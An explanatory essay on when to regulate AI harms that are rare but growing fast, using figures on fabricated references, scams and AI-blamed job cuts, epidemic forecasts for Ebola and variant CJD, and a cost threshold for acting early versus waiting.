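# When to Regulate an AI Harm That Is Rare but Growing Fast

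## Why a small, fast-growing harm is hard to regulate

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) affect few people at first and then multiply within months. A government that wants to limit such a harm must either pay for a measure while the harm is rare or wait until it is common. Invented references in medical research are one example. About one biomedical paper in 277 published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a study that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The share had grown about tenfold, but more than 99% of papers still had no invented references. These references most likely appear because chatbots make up studies that sound real and authors fail to check them.

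Suppose a ministry that funds research is considering requiring journals to check every reference before they publish. At the 2026 rate, the check would find no invented references in 276 of every 277 papers. But the faulty share has been doubling about every nine months, and at that pace one paper in ten would carry an invented reference before the end of 2029. The ministry cannot know whether the pace will hold. This is an easy case, because a computer can do most of the checking. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues got these figures by running 97.1 million references through an automated system, as reported in HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Many measures against AI harms cost far more, and the victims are often people rather than journals.

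### The basic measures of a harm

Prevalence is the share of a population that a harm affects at a given time or over a given period, and it can vary widely with the period chosen. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of a representative sample of 5,173 American adults, 6% said a scammer had tricked them out of money during 2025, and 24% said this had happened at some point in their adult lives.

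The number of new cases per period, such as a month or a year, changes as soon as a harm speeds up or slows down. Lifetime prevalence changes late, because a person who lost money to a scammer in 2010 stays in the 24% permanently. It could keep rising for years after scammers started finding fewer victims.

A report count includes only the cases that someone noticed and filed. In Gallup's survey, 79% of scam victims told somebody, most often a bank, but only 13% told the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or federal law enforcement. If that 13% rose to 26% while the number of victims stayed the same, the official count would double. A change like this, which comes from detection, definitions or filing and not from the harm, is called a reporting artefact.

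Counts of AI harms also depend on somebody recognising that AI played a part. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025, which counted 22,364 AI-related complaints out of more than a million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That count may well miss victims who never learned that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Any rise in the next report will reflect both more fraud and more people thinking to mention AI.

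The number of job cuts blamed on AI can differ widely from the number of jobs AI replaces. US employers blamed AI for 112,713 announced job cuts in the first seven months of 2026, against 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles these figures from the reasons employers give. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that her firm did not see AI replacing workers en masse in its data. Announced cuts of all kinds were down 41% over the first eleven months of the year (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). In November the AI count was more than 16 times October's, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. A jump that large more likely reflects a few large announcements than a sixteenfold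 change in AI's effect on jobs.

Severity is how much damage one case does. Scam victims in Gallup's data lost a median of $500 but a mean of $5,578, because a few lost tens of thousands. The median describes the typical victim, but total damage is the mean multiplied by the number of cases, so a rare harm with a few terrible cases can outweigh a common, mild one. Scam losses can be compared in dollars, but humiliation and suicide have no common unit, so a regulator has to compare them by judgement rather than by formula.

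Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its present rate of growth. If a quantity goes from *a* to *b* over a time *t*, then

doubling time = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*).

The share of papers with invented references doubled about every nine months between 2023 and 2025, from one in 2,828 to one in 458, and grew at about the same rate from 2025 to early 2026. Growth is seldom this regular. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, listed the US court filings in which a researcher named Charlotin had found invented citations: 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 by late July 2026. From 2024 to 2025, the count doubled about every three months. If filings continued at the 2026 pace until December, the doubling time would lengthen to about ten months. The total was small throughout. An article on Social Science Space, a website on social research, called an earlier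 total of 719 cases "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, a new kind of fraud catches each victim only once. It has 100 victims in its first three months, and the number of new victims doubles every three months after that.

| Year | New cases in the year | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.015% (1 in 6,667) |
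| 2 | 24,000 | 0.24% (1 in 417) |
| 3 | 384,000 | 3.84% (1 in 26) |

At the end of the first year the fraud is rare but growing sixteenfold a year. If the government notices it then and needs two years to pass a law and make it work, another 408,000 people lose money during those two years. This delay, from the first credible warning to a measure that works in practice, is the response lag.

The same arithmetic gives 6.1 million victims in the fourth year, well over half the country, which is implausible. Growth of this kind eventually has to slow and flatten out, following what statisticians call an S-curve. If new cases had stopped growing at the end of the second year, the fraud would have been catching about 51,000 people a year when the law took effect, about a seventh of the third-year figure in the table. But the government has to decide at the end of year one, when the data would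 be the same whether growth was going to stop after the second year or continue through the third.

A survey would be of little use to a government at that point. In a sample of 5,173 people, the size of Gallup's, a prevalence of 0.015% would yield fewer than one victim on average. A year later the same survey would find about a dozen. Governments therefore tend not to have good prevalence figures until a harm is common enough for a survey to find. Before then they have mostly report counts, which are the figures most prone to artefacts.

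### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this predicament the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They argue that AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

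Evidence comes slowly, and waiting does not remove all of the causes. Most of what researchers know about harm from AI-generated fakes comes from databases of incidents, and few studies have measured a whole population. Victims of fraud keep quiet out of embarrassment. AI developers have commercial reasons to withhold information, and pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a product will do in use. A government that waits without funding data collection may know little more a year later.

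Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use the same phrase in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* for the harder case of harms grave enough to damage humanity as a whole. They hold that nobody can wait to see such a harm happen before deciding how to prevent it. A rare but growing harm leaves more room to wait, because it has already happened to some people and each month brings more data, though more people are harmed in the meantime. In the invented country, 24,000 more people would have been harmed during a second year of watching.

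The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, few people own it and no industry depends on it, so it is easy to change, but people cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, work, habits and investment depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

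The two dilemmas overlap, but delay does a different kind of damage in each. In the evidence dilemma, more people are harmed while regulators wait, whereas in Collingridge's, regulators lose control, because a measure that would have worked early may work badly or not at all later. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run, are an unusually sharp example of this loss of control. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. A rule about what developers must build in before release can therefore help a good deal, but the same rule adopted a year later would apply only to models not yet released.

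Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct when they turn out wrong; he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice applies to laws as much as to machines. Once a statute passes, an agency enforces it, compliance staff learn it and firms sell the software it requires, and soon all of them have reasons to keep it. This is one way an ineffective measure becomes entrenched, so choosing the right measure matters nearly as much as choosing when to act.

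### From required reporting to bans

Governments can choose from measures that differ in cost and in how easily a later government can withdraw them. A measure is reversible if a government can withdraw it and recover most of its cost.

| Measure | What it requires | Who bears most of the cost | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reporting | Companies pass on the cases they learn of | Companies, in staff time | Easily, and the data keep their value |
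| Warnings | Services label content or alert users | Services, in small design changes | Easily |
| Removal duties | Platforms take content down after a complaint | Platforms, and people whose lawful posts come down by mistake | Fairly easily, though platforms do not get back what they spent |
| Criminal offences | Police and courts pursue individuals | Defendants, police and courts | Repeal is simple, but past punishments remain |
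| Product limits | Developers block functions or restrict who may use them | Developers and lawful users | It depends on how the developer built the limit |
| Bans | Companies withdraw a product altogether | Makers and all lawful users | With difficulty, once firms have closed and users have left |

The cheap measures at the top are also weak. A duty to report doesn't stop scams by itself, but it gives regulators information, which another institution sometimes already has. The victims Gallup surveyed mostly told their banks, so requiring banks to pass on their numbers would fill much of the gap in the federal count. Warnings do slightly more. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers identified correctly only from 10.7% to 21.6%. Labels also don't help someone humiliated by a fake that every viewer knows is fake.

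Stronger measures are hard to apply to everyone who causes the harm. A criminal offence works only if the police can find the offender, and it is difficult to trace AI-generated content to the person who made it, especially if they used an open-weight model. Limits on products, such as filters or access for vetted users only, can work on a service that a company runs itself, but people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can get around them.

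Rules that cost more or inconvenience more people are not always harder to reverse. A parliament can create a criminal offence for very little money, but repealing it cannot give back a year someone has spent in prison. A filter on a finished chatbot may annoy millions of users, but the developer can switch it off in an afternoon. If the developer instead removed a whole class of material from the model's training data, reversing that would mean retraining the model.

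Strong measures are usually hard to reverse, so a government can't simply impose one at the first warning and drop it if the warning proves wrong. It has to judge whether the harm is really growing or more people are just looking for it and reporting it, and whether the growth will continue and up to what level. It also has to weigh the two mistakes it could make. Acting on a false alarm means taking expensive action against a harm that would have stayed small anyway, and the burden falls largely on companies and on users who did nothing wrong. If the government acts too late, victims will already have suffered large and avoidable damage. People disagree about how much proof a government should want before it acts, in large part because they disagree about which mistake does more damage.

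## What an early growth curve can and cannot show

A regulator who notices a harm in its first year may have only a dozen monthly counts. Those are enough to estimate how fast the harm is growing, but they contain almost no information about when the growth will slow or how many people the harm will eventually affect.

### Exponential and logistic growth

In exponential growth, the number of cases added in any short period is proportional to the number that already exist. If *y*₀ is the count at the start and *k* is the growth rate, the count at time *t* is

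*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ × e^(*kt*)

and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *k*. Nothing in this equation ever slows the growth. The logistic curve, the standard form of the S-curve, adds a brake:

growth per unit of time = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

Here *L* is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. While *y* is a tiny fraction of *L*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the growth is practically exponential. When *y* reaches half of *L*, the bracket has fallen to 0.5 and the curve is at its steepest. This is the turning point, after which each month adds fewer cases than the month before. Solving the equation gives

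*y*(*t*) = *L* ÷ (1 + (*L*/*y*₀ − 1) × e^(−*kt*))

Two harms can both start at 100 cases and at first double every six months, even if one has a ceiling of 10,000 cases, perhaps because it can only affect people in a small profession, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000,000.

| Time since the start | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 388 | 400 | 400 |
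| 2 years | 1,391 | 1,598 | 1,600 |
| 3 years | 3,926 | 6,360 | 6,400 |
| 5 years | 9,118 | 92,897 | 102,400 |

After one year, two harms whose final sizes differ a hundredfold are only 12 cases apart. A count of 400 independent cases typically varies by chance by about 20 in either direction (the square root of 400), so nobody could tell the two harms apart from these counts.

The 13% gap after two years is not enough to show that there is a ceiling, because the regulator does not know that the doubling time started at exactly six months. A harm with no ceiling and a doubling time of 6.3 months would also reach 1,391 cases after two years. After one year it would have reached 373 cases, against 388 for the harm with the low ceiling, so the evidence for a ceiling is a difference of 15 cases in the middle of the series.

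In principle, three perfectly accurate counts are enough to determine a logistic curve. Counts of 100, 388 and 1,391 give a ceiling of about 10,000. Missing 15 cases at the end of the first year would raise that estimate to more than three million, and counting 16 too many would lower it to about 5,400. The estimated growth rate would hardly change in either case, because every count helps to determine it. The ceiling affects early counts only by slowing growth, and after one year it has slowed the growth of the smaller harm by just 4%.

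### Curves that no early data can tell apart

This calculation assumes that the harm follows a logistic curve, and it may not. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves whose growth rate stays constant until the count reaches half its ceiling, then falls steadily to zero. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited perfect data could not tell them apart. If the harm with a ceiling of 10,000 behaved like this, it would match the one with the higher ceiling exactly for two years and ten months, and about a year later it would have almost stopped growing.

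Growth could plausibly slow suddenly because populations contain groups that differ from one another. Marketing researchers divide the buyers of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales come entirely from the first two groups, who may behave quite differently from everybody else. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Case numbers in the two epidemics were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Similarly, if the first people to misuse an AI tool are technically skilled hobbyists, their numbers would be a poor guide to misuse once a phone app does the same job.

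Curves fitted to early data tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits usually place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. When they sampled five noisy points from a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, and did this 500 times, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. It was 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance from the start. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a large review of the field, describes a simulation study of 35,000 S-curve fits that found the same bias. A July 2020 paper, for example, forecast about 14 million total COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

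Better data help less than one might expect. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 figures up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into a national lockdown. The curve had already begun to bend, yet the epidemic peaked in only 26% of the model's possible futures. In the other 74%, the lockdown slowed the epidemic for a while, then exponential growth resumed at a lower rate. The actual peak came around 18 April, but this doesn't prove that 26% was too low, because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which may have changed the odds.

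Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with invented, error-free data, and the range of possible futures was still wide. Adding more days of data did not always narrow it. Spain was a hard case because its lockdown was close to the threshold between stopping the epidemic and only slowing it, where small differences matter most. Still, a regulator who sees growth slow after a new measure can't assume that the measure is enough to stop the harm.

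Forecasts improve greatly once the turning point has passed, but by then about half the cases on a logistic curve have already occurred. Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 counts from China and Italy, and the fits became stable only when growth had matured. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the final total settled just after the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that each turning point in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak became detectable only five to ten days after it happened.

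### Small counts and large percentages

When counts are very small, even the growth rate is uncertain. Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD), a fatal brain disease that people caught from infected beef, killed 3 people in Britain in 1995 and 10 in 1996, more than three times as many. But if the underlying risk had been the same in both years, the 13 deaths would still have split at least that unevenly by chance about one time in eleven.

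Surveys of rare conditions have the same difficulty. Researchers who tested 8,318 stored British appendixes for signs of the infection found one positive, which gave an estimated prevalence of 120 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 892 per million. Chance also affects the final size of an outbreak. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* used theoretical models to show that this size can remain highly uncertain even when the forecaster knows the true rates of infection and recovery.

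A percentage increase doesn't show how small the starting number was. Growth from 2 cases to 20 is a 900% increase but adds 18 cases, while growth from 2,000 to 3,000 is only a 50% increase but adds 1,000. A headline that gives only the percentage makes the smaller problem look much worse. Extending such an early growth rate over several years also gives enormous totals, which is one reason to be cautious about the often-repeated forecast that eight million deepfakes would circulate in 2025.

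People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people shown the first few numbers of a doubling series tend to guess far too low when asked to continue it. A person who watched the larger harm in the table rise from 100 to 400 cases in its first year might expect another 300 cases each year, or 1,600 after five years. The true figure is 92,897. An official can therefore be too alarmed by a percentage and not alarmed enough by the count it came from, so it is safest to ask for the counts, the doubling time and the range of error together.

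### When reports grow and the harm does not

If people report a constant share of cases, even a very small one, the number of reports doubles as fast as the harm does. If that share changes, the growth in reports reflects both that change and the growth of the harm. For example, if reports double three times a year and the share of cases reported doubles once a year, the harm doubles twice a year, which is every six months rather than every four.

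A rising reporting rate alone can even make a harm appear to grow exponentially. Suppose a harm stays at 1,000 cases a month while the share that victims report rises from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years. Monthly reports would double each year, from 50 to 400. This can easily happen when victims tell each other about a hotline.

Reports of a harm can rise even when the harm itself does not. A new detection tool can find cases that were always there. A new category on a form, like the FBI's separate section for AI-related complaints, brings in cases that officials used to record elsewhere. A new legal duty, or a single large company that starts scanning its files, can multiply a national total within months, and something like this was behind the 2025 surge in AI-related reports to the US tipline for child abuse material.

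Recorded death rates from sporadic CJD, the most common form of the disease and one not caused by eating beef, rose gradually in Britain and in many other countries that monitored it systematically. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a medical review, attributes the rise partly to ageing populations and partly to greater awareness and more sensitive tests. Both explanations are probably right. A recorded increase is often partly real and partly an artefact of measurement.

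Counts can also be too low, especially the latest ones. In February 2025, the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) reported that deaths from all forms of CJD in Britain fell from 149 in 2023 to 93 in 2024. The 2024 figure included no inherited cases, after at least six in each of the previous six years, so much of the fall probably reflects cases that doctors had yet to confirm. Early economic statistics have the same weakness, because agencies base them on incomplete sources and revise them later. A forecaster who mixes old, corrected figures with new, uncorrected ones may see a slowdown that isn't there. Petropoulos and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to fit the model to figures as first published, so that every point has had about the same amount of correction.

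A regulator can check in several ways whether apparent growth is an artefact of how cases are found or reported. It can apply the same test to old and new material, as Topaz and colleagues did when they ran references from several years through one automated system. It can also divide the number of cases found by the number of checks made. If a platform scans ten times as many images and finds ten times as many illegal ones, the rate has not changed. Finally, it can count how many organisations file reports, since a jump that comes from one of them is more likely to reflect a change in its procedures than a change in how often the harm occurs.

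### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a forecast of the West African epidemic by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. By the end of August, officials had counted 3,685 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The forecast used a spreadsheet model that followed people from infection through incubation and illness to recovery or death. The model divided patients into those in hospital, those at home or in the community with some protection against spreading the disease, and those at home with none.

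They calculated that if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. They thought many cases were going unreported, so they compared the number of hospital beds their model implied with experts' estimates of beds in use and got a correction factor of 2.5. This raised the January figure to 1.4 million, more than one in eight people in the two countries.

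The paper also contained a much more hopeful scenario, in which the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other protected settings by late December. If the build-up started on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day, but starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, and said the higher figures would become very unlikely as the promised international help arrived.

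The model did well over short periods. About two weeks after the last data used, its estimates were 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone. The January figure was projected almost five months ahead, and errors in the doubling time compound over that long. If the doubling time were 25 days instead of 20, the final total would be only a little more than a third as large.

The catastrophe projected for January did not happen. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) reported that the model had projected about 23,000 cases in Liberia by 31 October, while officials reported 6,525. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimated that each patient infected more than 2.3 others on average until mid-October, after which the figure fell well below one in Liberia but stayed around 1.9 in Sierra Leone. The change was hard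 to see at the time. In November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) reported that different models gave different answers about whether the epidemic in Liberia was slowing. When the epidemic ended in 2016, the World Health Organization had counted about 28,600 cases in the three countries.

### How to score a forecast that prompts action

The CDC projected 1.4 million Ebola cases if nobody did more to stop the disease. People then did much more, so the lower actual number of cases does not show that the projection was wrong. A later CDC account, *Ebola in West Africa*, credits the projection with making the American and global response faster and larger, and mentions that the African Union sent nearly 1,000 staff. The CDC was judging its own work, but the claim is plausible. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a gloomy forecast has succeeded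 if it leads to action that prevents the outcome.

Someone who raised a false alarm can use this defence too, saying that the harm stayed small because the warning worked. We can test this claim by estimating what the measures achieved and checking whether that accounts for the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Washington and Meltzer ran the Ebola model again, first with the actual share of Liberian patients in treatment units or other protected settings, and then with no patients in them. They concluded that this care had prevented about 9,100 cases by the end of October.

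The gap between the projected and reported figures was about 16,500, so the care explains a little over half of it. Some of the rest may be due to other changes in behaviour or to unreported cases, and the original projection may also have been too steep. The estimate of 9,100 comes from the same model as the projection, so it is not independent evidence.

Forecasters can make their warnings easier to judge by publishing their assumptions and short-range predictions that can be checked before any new measure takes effect. The two-week check on the Ebola model was a test of this kind. A warning about an AI harm could include the number of cases expected next month as well as the number expected in three years. If next month's number turns out far too high before anybody has acted, the three-year number deserves less trust.

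### Variant CJD in Britain

The forecasts for variant CJD are easier to score, because the most important control measures came before them. British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in 1986. The government banned the cattle feed that spread it in 1988, and in 1996 announced a possible link with the new human disease. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues estimated in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (2002) that about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the British food supply. By 2000, therefore, most of the people who would ever fall ill had already eaten the beef, and forecasters had to work out how many there were.

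Annual deaths from 1995 to 2000 were 3, 10, 10, 18, 15 and 28. Ghani and colleagues found the increase statistically significant and in line with the early phase of an epidemic. In 2000 the same research group had put the eventual death toll somewhere between 63 and 136,000, a forecast that Ingham (2003), reporting for Agence France-Presse, said covered the following 40 years. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson, one of the group, later told Prospect magazine that they had not known how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to appear. The deaths so far were consistent with either a few infected people, most of whom would fall ill soon, or a huge number, most of whom would fall ill decades later.

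Deaths then fell to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002. In 2003 the group published new projections. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, reported how far the upper limit of the 95% range for future deaths had dropped as each year's data came in:

| Data up to the end of | Upper limit for future deaths |
|---|---|
| 2000 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | about 7,000 |
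| 2002 | 540 |

Their best estimate was now only 40 future deaths. They attributed the change entirely to the fall in deaths over two years and to the steady age pattern of the victims. The sharp drop in the upper limit fits what Sandberg and colleagues say about S-curves. The ceiling was hard to estimate while deaths were rising, and two years of falling deaths made it much easier. When the group added the one positive appendix sample to the calculation, the best estimate rose to 100 and the upper limit rose almost fivefold, to 2,600.

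By February 2025, variant CJD had killed 178 people in Britain, and no patients were still alive. Of these deaths, 57 came after 2002, a number between the group's two best estimates of 40 and 100. More data did not always produce a better forecast. A 2010 study gave a median of 390 further cases, with a range from 84 to 3,000, but fewer than ten have followed. Its highest figures relied on the assumption that many people carried the infection without symptoms and would pass it on. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, now estimate a 48% chance of no further cases and expect 2.7 on average.

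The range published in 2000 contained the true figure, near its bottom end. But the top of the range was more than 2,000 times the bottom, so a minister could not use it to decide how much to spend. It was more useful as a guide to research, because it showed that the outcome would depend on two unknowns, infectiousness and incubation time.

### Outside facts that can bound a ceiling

A regulator can learn little about the ceiling from early counts and has to look for evidence elsewhere. The simplest limit is the number of people exposed. For example, a harm that happens only to users of a certain kind of chatbot cannot affect more people than use it. In the simplest epidemic models, the limit is lower than the whole population because immunity slows the spread. If each patient would infect two others at the outset, the epidemic begins to decline once half the population has had the disease.

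The number of people exposed to a harm limits how many it can affect, but for many harms this limit is too high to be very useful. Millions of British people had eaten beef, for example, and 178 died of variant CJD. Exposure is more informative when it is narrow, as with a fraud aimed at customers of a single bank. It can also show how far along the curve a harm has come. According to one rule of thumb, forecasts become reliable once the count has passed a third of its ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues would trust this only when independent evidence fixes the ceiling. A ceiling estimated from the same early counts would be as unreliable as a forecast made from them.

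The effort and risk that offenders face also limit how common a harm can become. A fraudster who phones victims one at a time can reach only so many in a day, and stops when another call is not worth the effort or the risk of arrest. If software makes the calls, labour largely stops being a limit and the ceiling rises. Counts from before the software existed are then a poor guide to later growth. The Bass model, used to forecast sales of new products, describes how purchases spread from innovators to imitators. It assumes a fixed number of potential buyers, but Petropoulos and colleagues describe later versions that let this number change over time or add the effects of prices and government policy. A regulator can directly increase the effort and risk for offenders by making the tool harder to get or punishment more likely.

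Demand matters as well, because someone has to want to commit an offence even if it costs nothing. The number of people who would make a fake nude picture of a classmate may be much smaller than the number who could. Some harms also depend on how victims behave. For example, a scam may bring in less money once most people have heard of it.

Surveys can measure demand early. A survey of 5,000 people is too small to measure a harm that affects 0.015% of the population, but if 5% of people had tried the tool that causes it, the survey would include about 250 of them. Some people will not admit to using such a tool, so the true share may be higher than the survey shows.

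None of these limits shows when growth will slow. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used the fact that the world's oil is finite to forecast that global production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of papers predicted that the peak was near. A limit on the ceiling can still show whether a government needs to prepare for a very large harm. Two years into the example above, with about 1,400 or 1,600 cases, the counts alone suggest a ceiling of at least 3,000. If only 10,000 people could ever be victims, the government knows the harm can't grow beyond that, but if a million could, it has to plan for a harm that may be hundreds of times larger than the current one.

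## What it costs to act too early or too late

Early counts rarely show whether a harm will keep growing, so a government usually has to decide based on a probability. How high that probability should be before the government acts depends on how much damage a false alarm would do and how much a late response would do.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose a measure costs *C*. If the government acts now and the harm stays small, it withdraws the measure and loses a share *s* of that cost, where *s* is 1 if it can recover nothing and 0 if it can recover everything. If the harm keeps growing, which has probability *p*, waiting a year allows extra damage *D*. For now, assume that a year of waiting shows whether the harm is growing, and that the government then acts if it is.

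| | Harm keeps growing (probability *p*) | Harm stays small (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | *C* | *sC* |
| Wait a year | *C* + *D* | 0 |

If the harm keeps growing, the government pays *C* sooner or later, so waiting costs it only *D*. If the harm stays small, acting costs it *sC*. On average, acting now is cheaper when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *sC*

which rearranges to

*p* > *sC* ÷ (*sC* + *D*).

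| Cost of the measure (*C*) | Share lost if needless (*s*) | Extra damage from a year's wait (*D*) | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | all | $40 million | 20% |
| $10 million | half | $40 million | 11% |
| $10 million | all | $5 million | 67% |

A threshold of 20% means that a government should sometimes act on a warning that is probably false. If it acts on five such warnings and one proves right, it wastes $10 million four times and saves $40 million once, so it breaks even. If it could recover half of each wasted $10 million, the threshold would fall to 11%. This arithmetic supports Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct.

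*D* includes only the damage the measure would prevent. If waiting a year allows $40 million of damage but the measure would prevent only a tenth of it, *D* is $4 million and the threshold rises from 20% to 71%. The formula also assumes that a government drops a needless measure after a year. If the measure costs $10 million every year and repeal takes five years, a false alarm costs $50 million and the threshold, with *D* at $40 million, is 56%.

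A minister who cannot put a price on a harm can still use the formula to work out how bad the harm must be to justify acting now. If the harm has a 25% chance of continuing to grow and a false alarm would waste $10 million, acting now is worthwhile when a year's extra damage would be worse than losing $30 million. The minister then has to judge whether, say, 500 more victims would be worse than that, which is easier than putting an exact price on each victim.

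### Damage during the response lag

If a harm doubles every six months and the law it prompts takes two years to work, the harm will be 16 times as large by then, because two years contain four doublings. In general, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(response lag / doubling time).

| Doubling time | Growth during a one-year lag | Growth during a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
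| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2 times |

The lag also changes *D*. If a law takes two years to work, passing it a year from now instead of today leaves people unprotected during the third year, so the extra damage from waiting is the damage done in that year. Suppose a harm will do $2.5 million of damage in the coming year and doubles every six months, and a measure against it costs $10 million, none of it recoverable. If the measure worked at once, waiting a year would add $2.5 million of damage and the threshold would be 80%. With a two-year lag, waiting a year would add $40 million and the threshold would be 20%.

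This doesn't make the case for acting four times as strong, because the harm now has to keep growing for three years instead of one. If growth has a 60% chance of continuing each year, it has only a 22% chance of continuing for all three. At these odds, a government should wait if the measure works immediately, since 60% is below the 80% threshold for acting. It should narrowly favor acting if the measure takes two years to work, since 22% is just above the 20% threshold.

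Much of the lag comes from inexpensive work, such as drafting the law, hiring staff and testing the software companies will have to use. A government can start this work and cancel before the expensive part begins. If cancelling in the first year would waste only $2 million of the $10 million, the threshold for starting is about 5%. Some proposals would make the expensive part depend on a trigger.

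### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed choices that can't be undone, such as building on a natural area. They showed that if a planner expects to learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value. Leaving the land alone for now gives the planner time to learn how precious it is before deciding whether to build.

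A costly measure against an AI harm resembles the building project. If *C* is $10 million, none of it recoverable, *D* is $40 million, and the harm has a 15% chance of continuing to grow, then on average acting now wastes $8.5 million and waiting costs $6 million. Waiting is therefore better by $2.5 million.

Irreversible damage, on the other hand, favors acting early. Nothing can undo a suicide, and if a year's wait lets a harmful tool such as an open-weight model spread beyond control, *D* has to include the damage it does in every later year. Calling for caution doesn't settle when to act, because a government can be cautious about either the measure or the harm. It has to ask which would be harder to undo, and how much would be lost as a result.

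Option value also depends on learning something. Suppose that, if the harm is a false alarm, the coming year's data have only a chance *q* of showing it, and that the government will act next year unless the data reassure it. Waiting then saves the wasted cost less often, and the threshold falls to

*qsC* ÷ (*qsC* + *D*).

In the case with the 67% threshold, the measure costs $10 million and a year's wait costs $5 million. If next year's data have an even chance of exposing a false alarm, the threshold falls to 50%. If the chance is one in ten, it falls to 17%, because the government would probably face the same decision next year with more victims.

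If a government would not act on the same evidence next year either, it has decided not to act, and it should compare the cost of the measure with the damage over all the years ahead. Waiting can provide a lot of information, as it did in Britain when variant CJD deaths fell for two years. It rarely provides such clear information while a harm is still in its early growth, although a government can raise *q* by paying for a survey or a consistent yearly count.

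### Two models of AI adoption

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI as a whole, asking how fast an economy should adopt it when its harms are uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that makes output grow faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

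A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster soon, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the lasting damage if it can't. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first and the others should follow as confidence grows.

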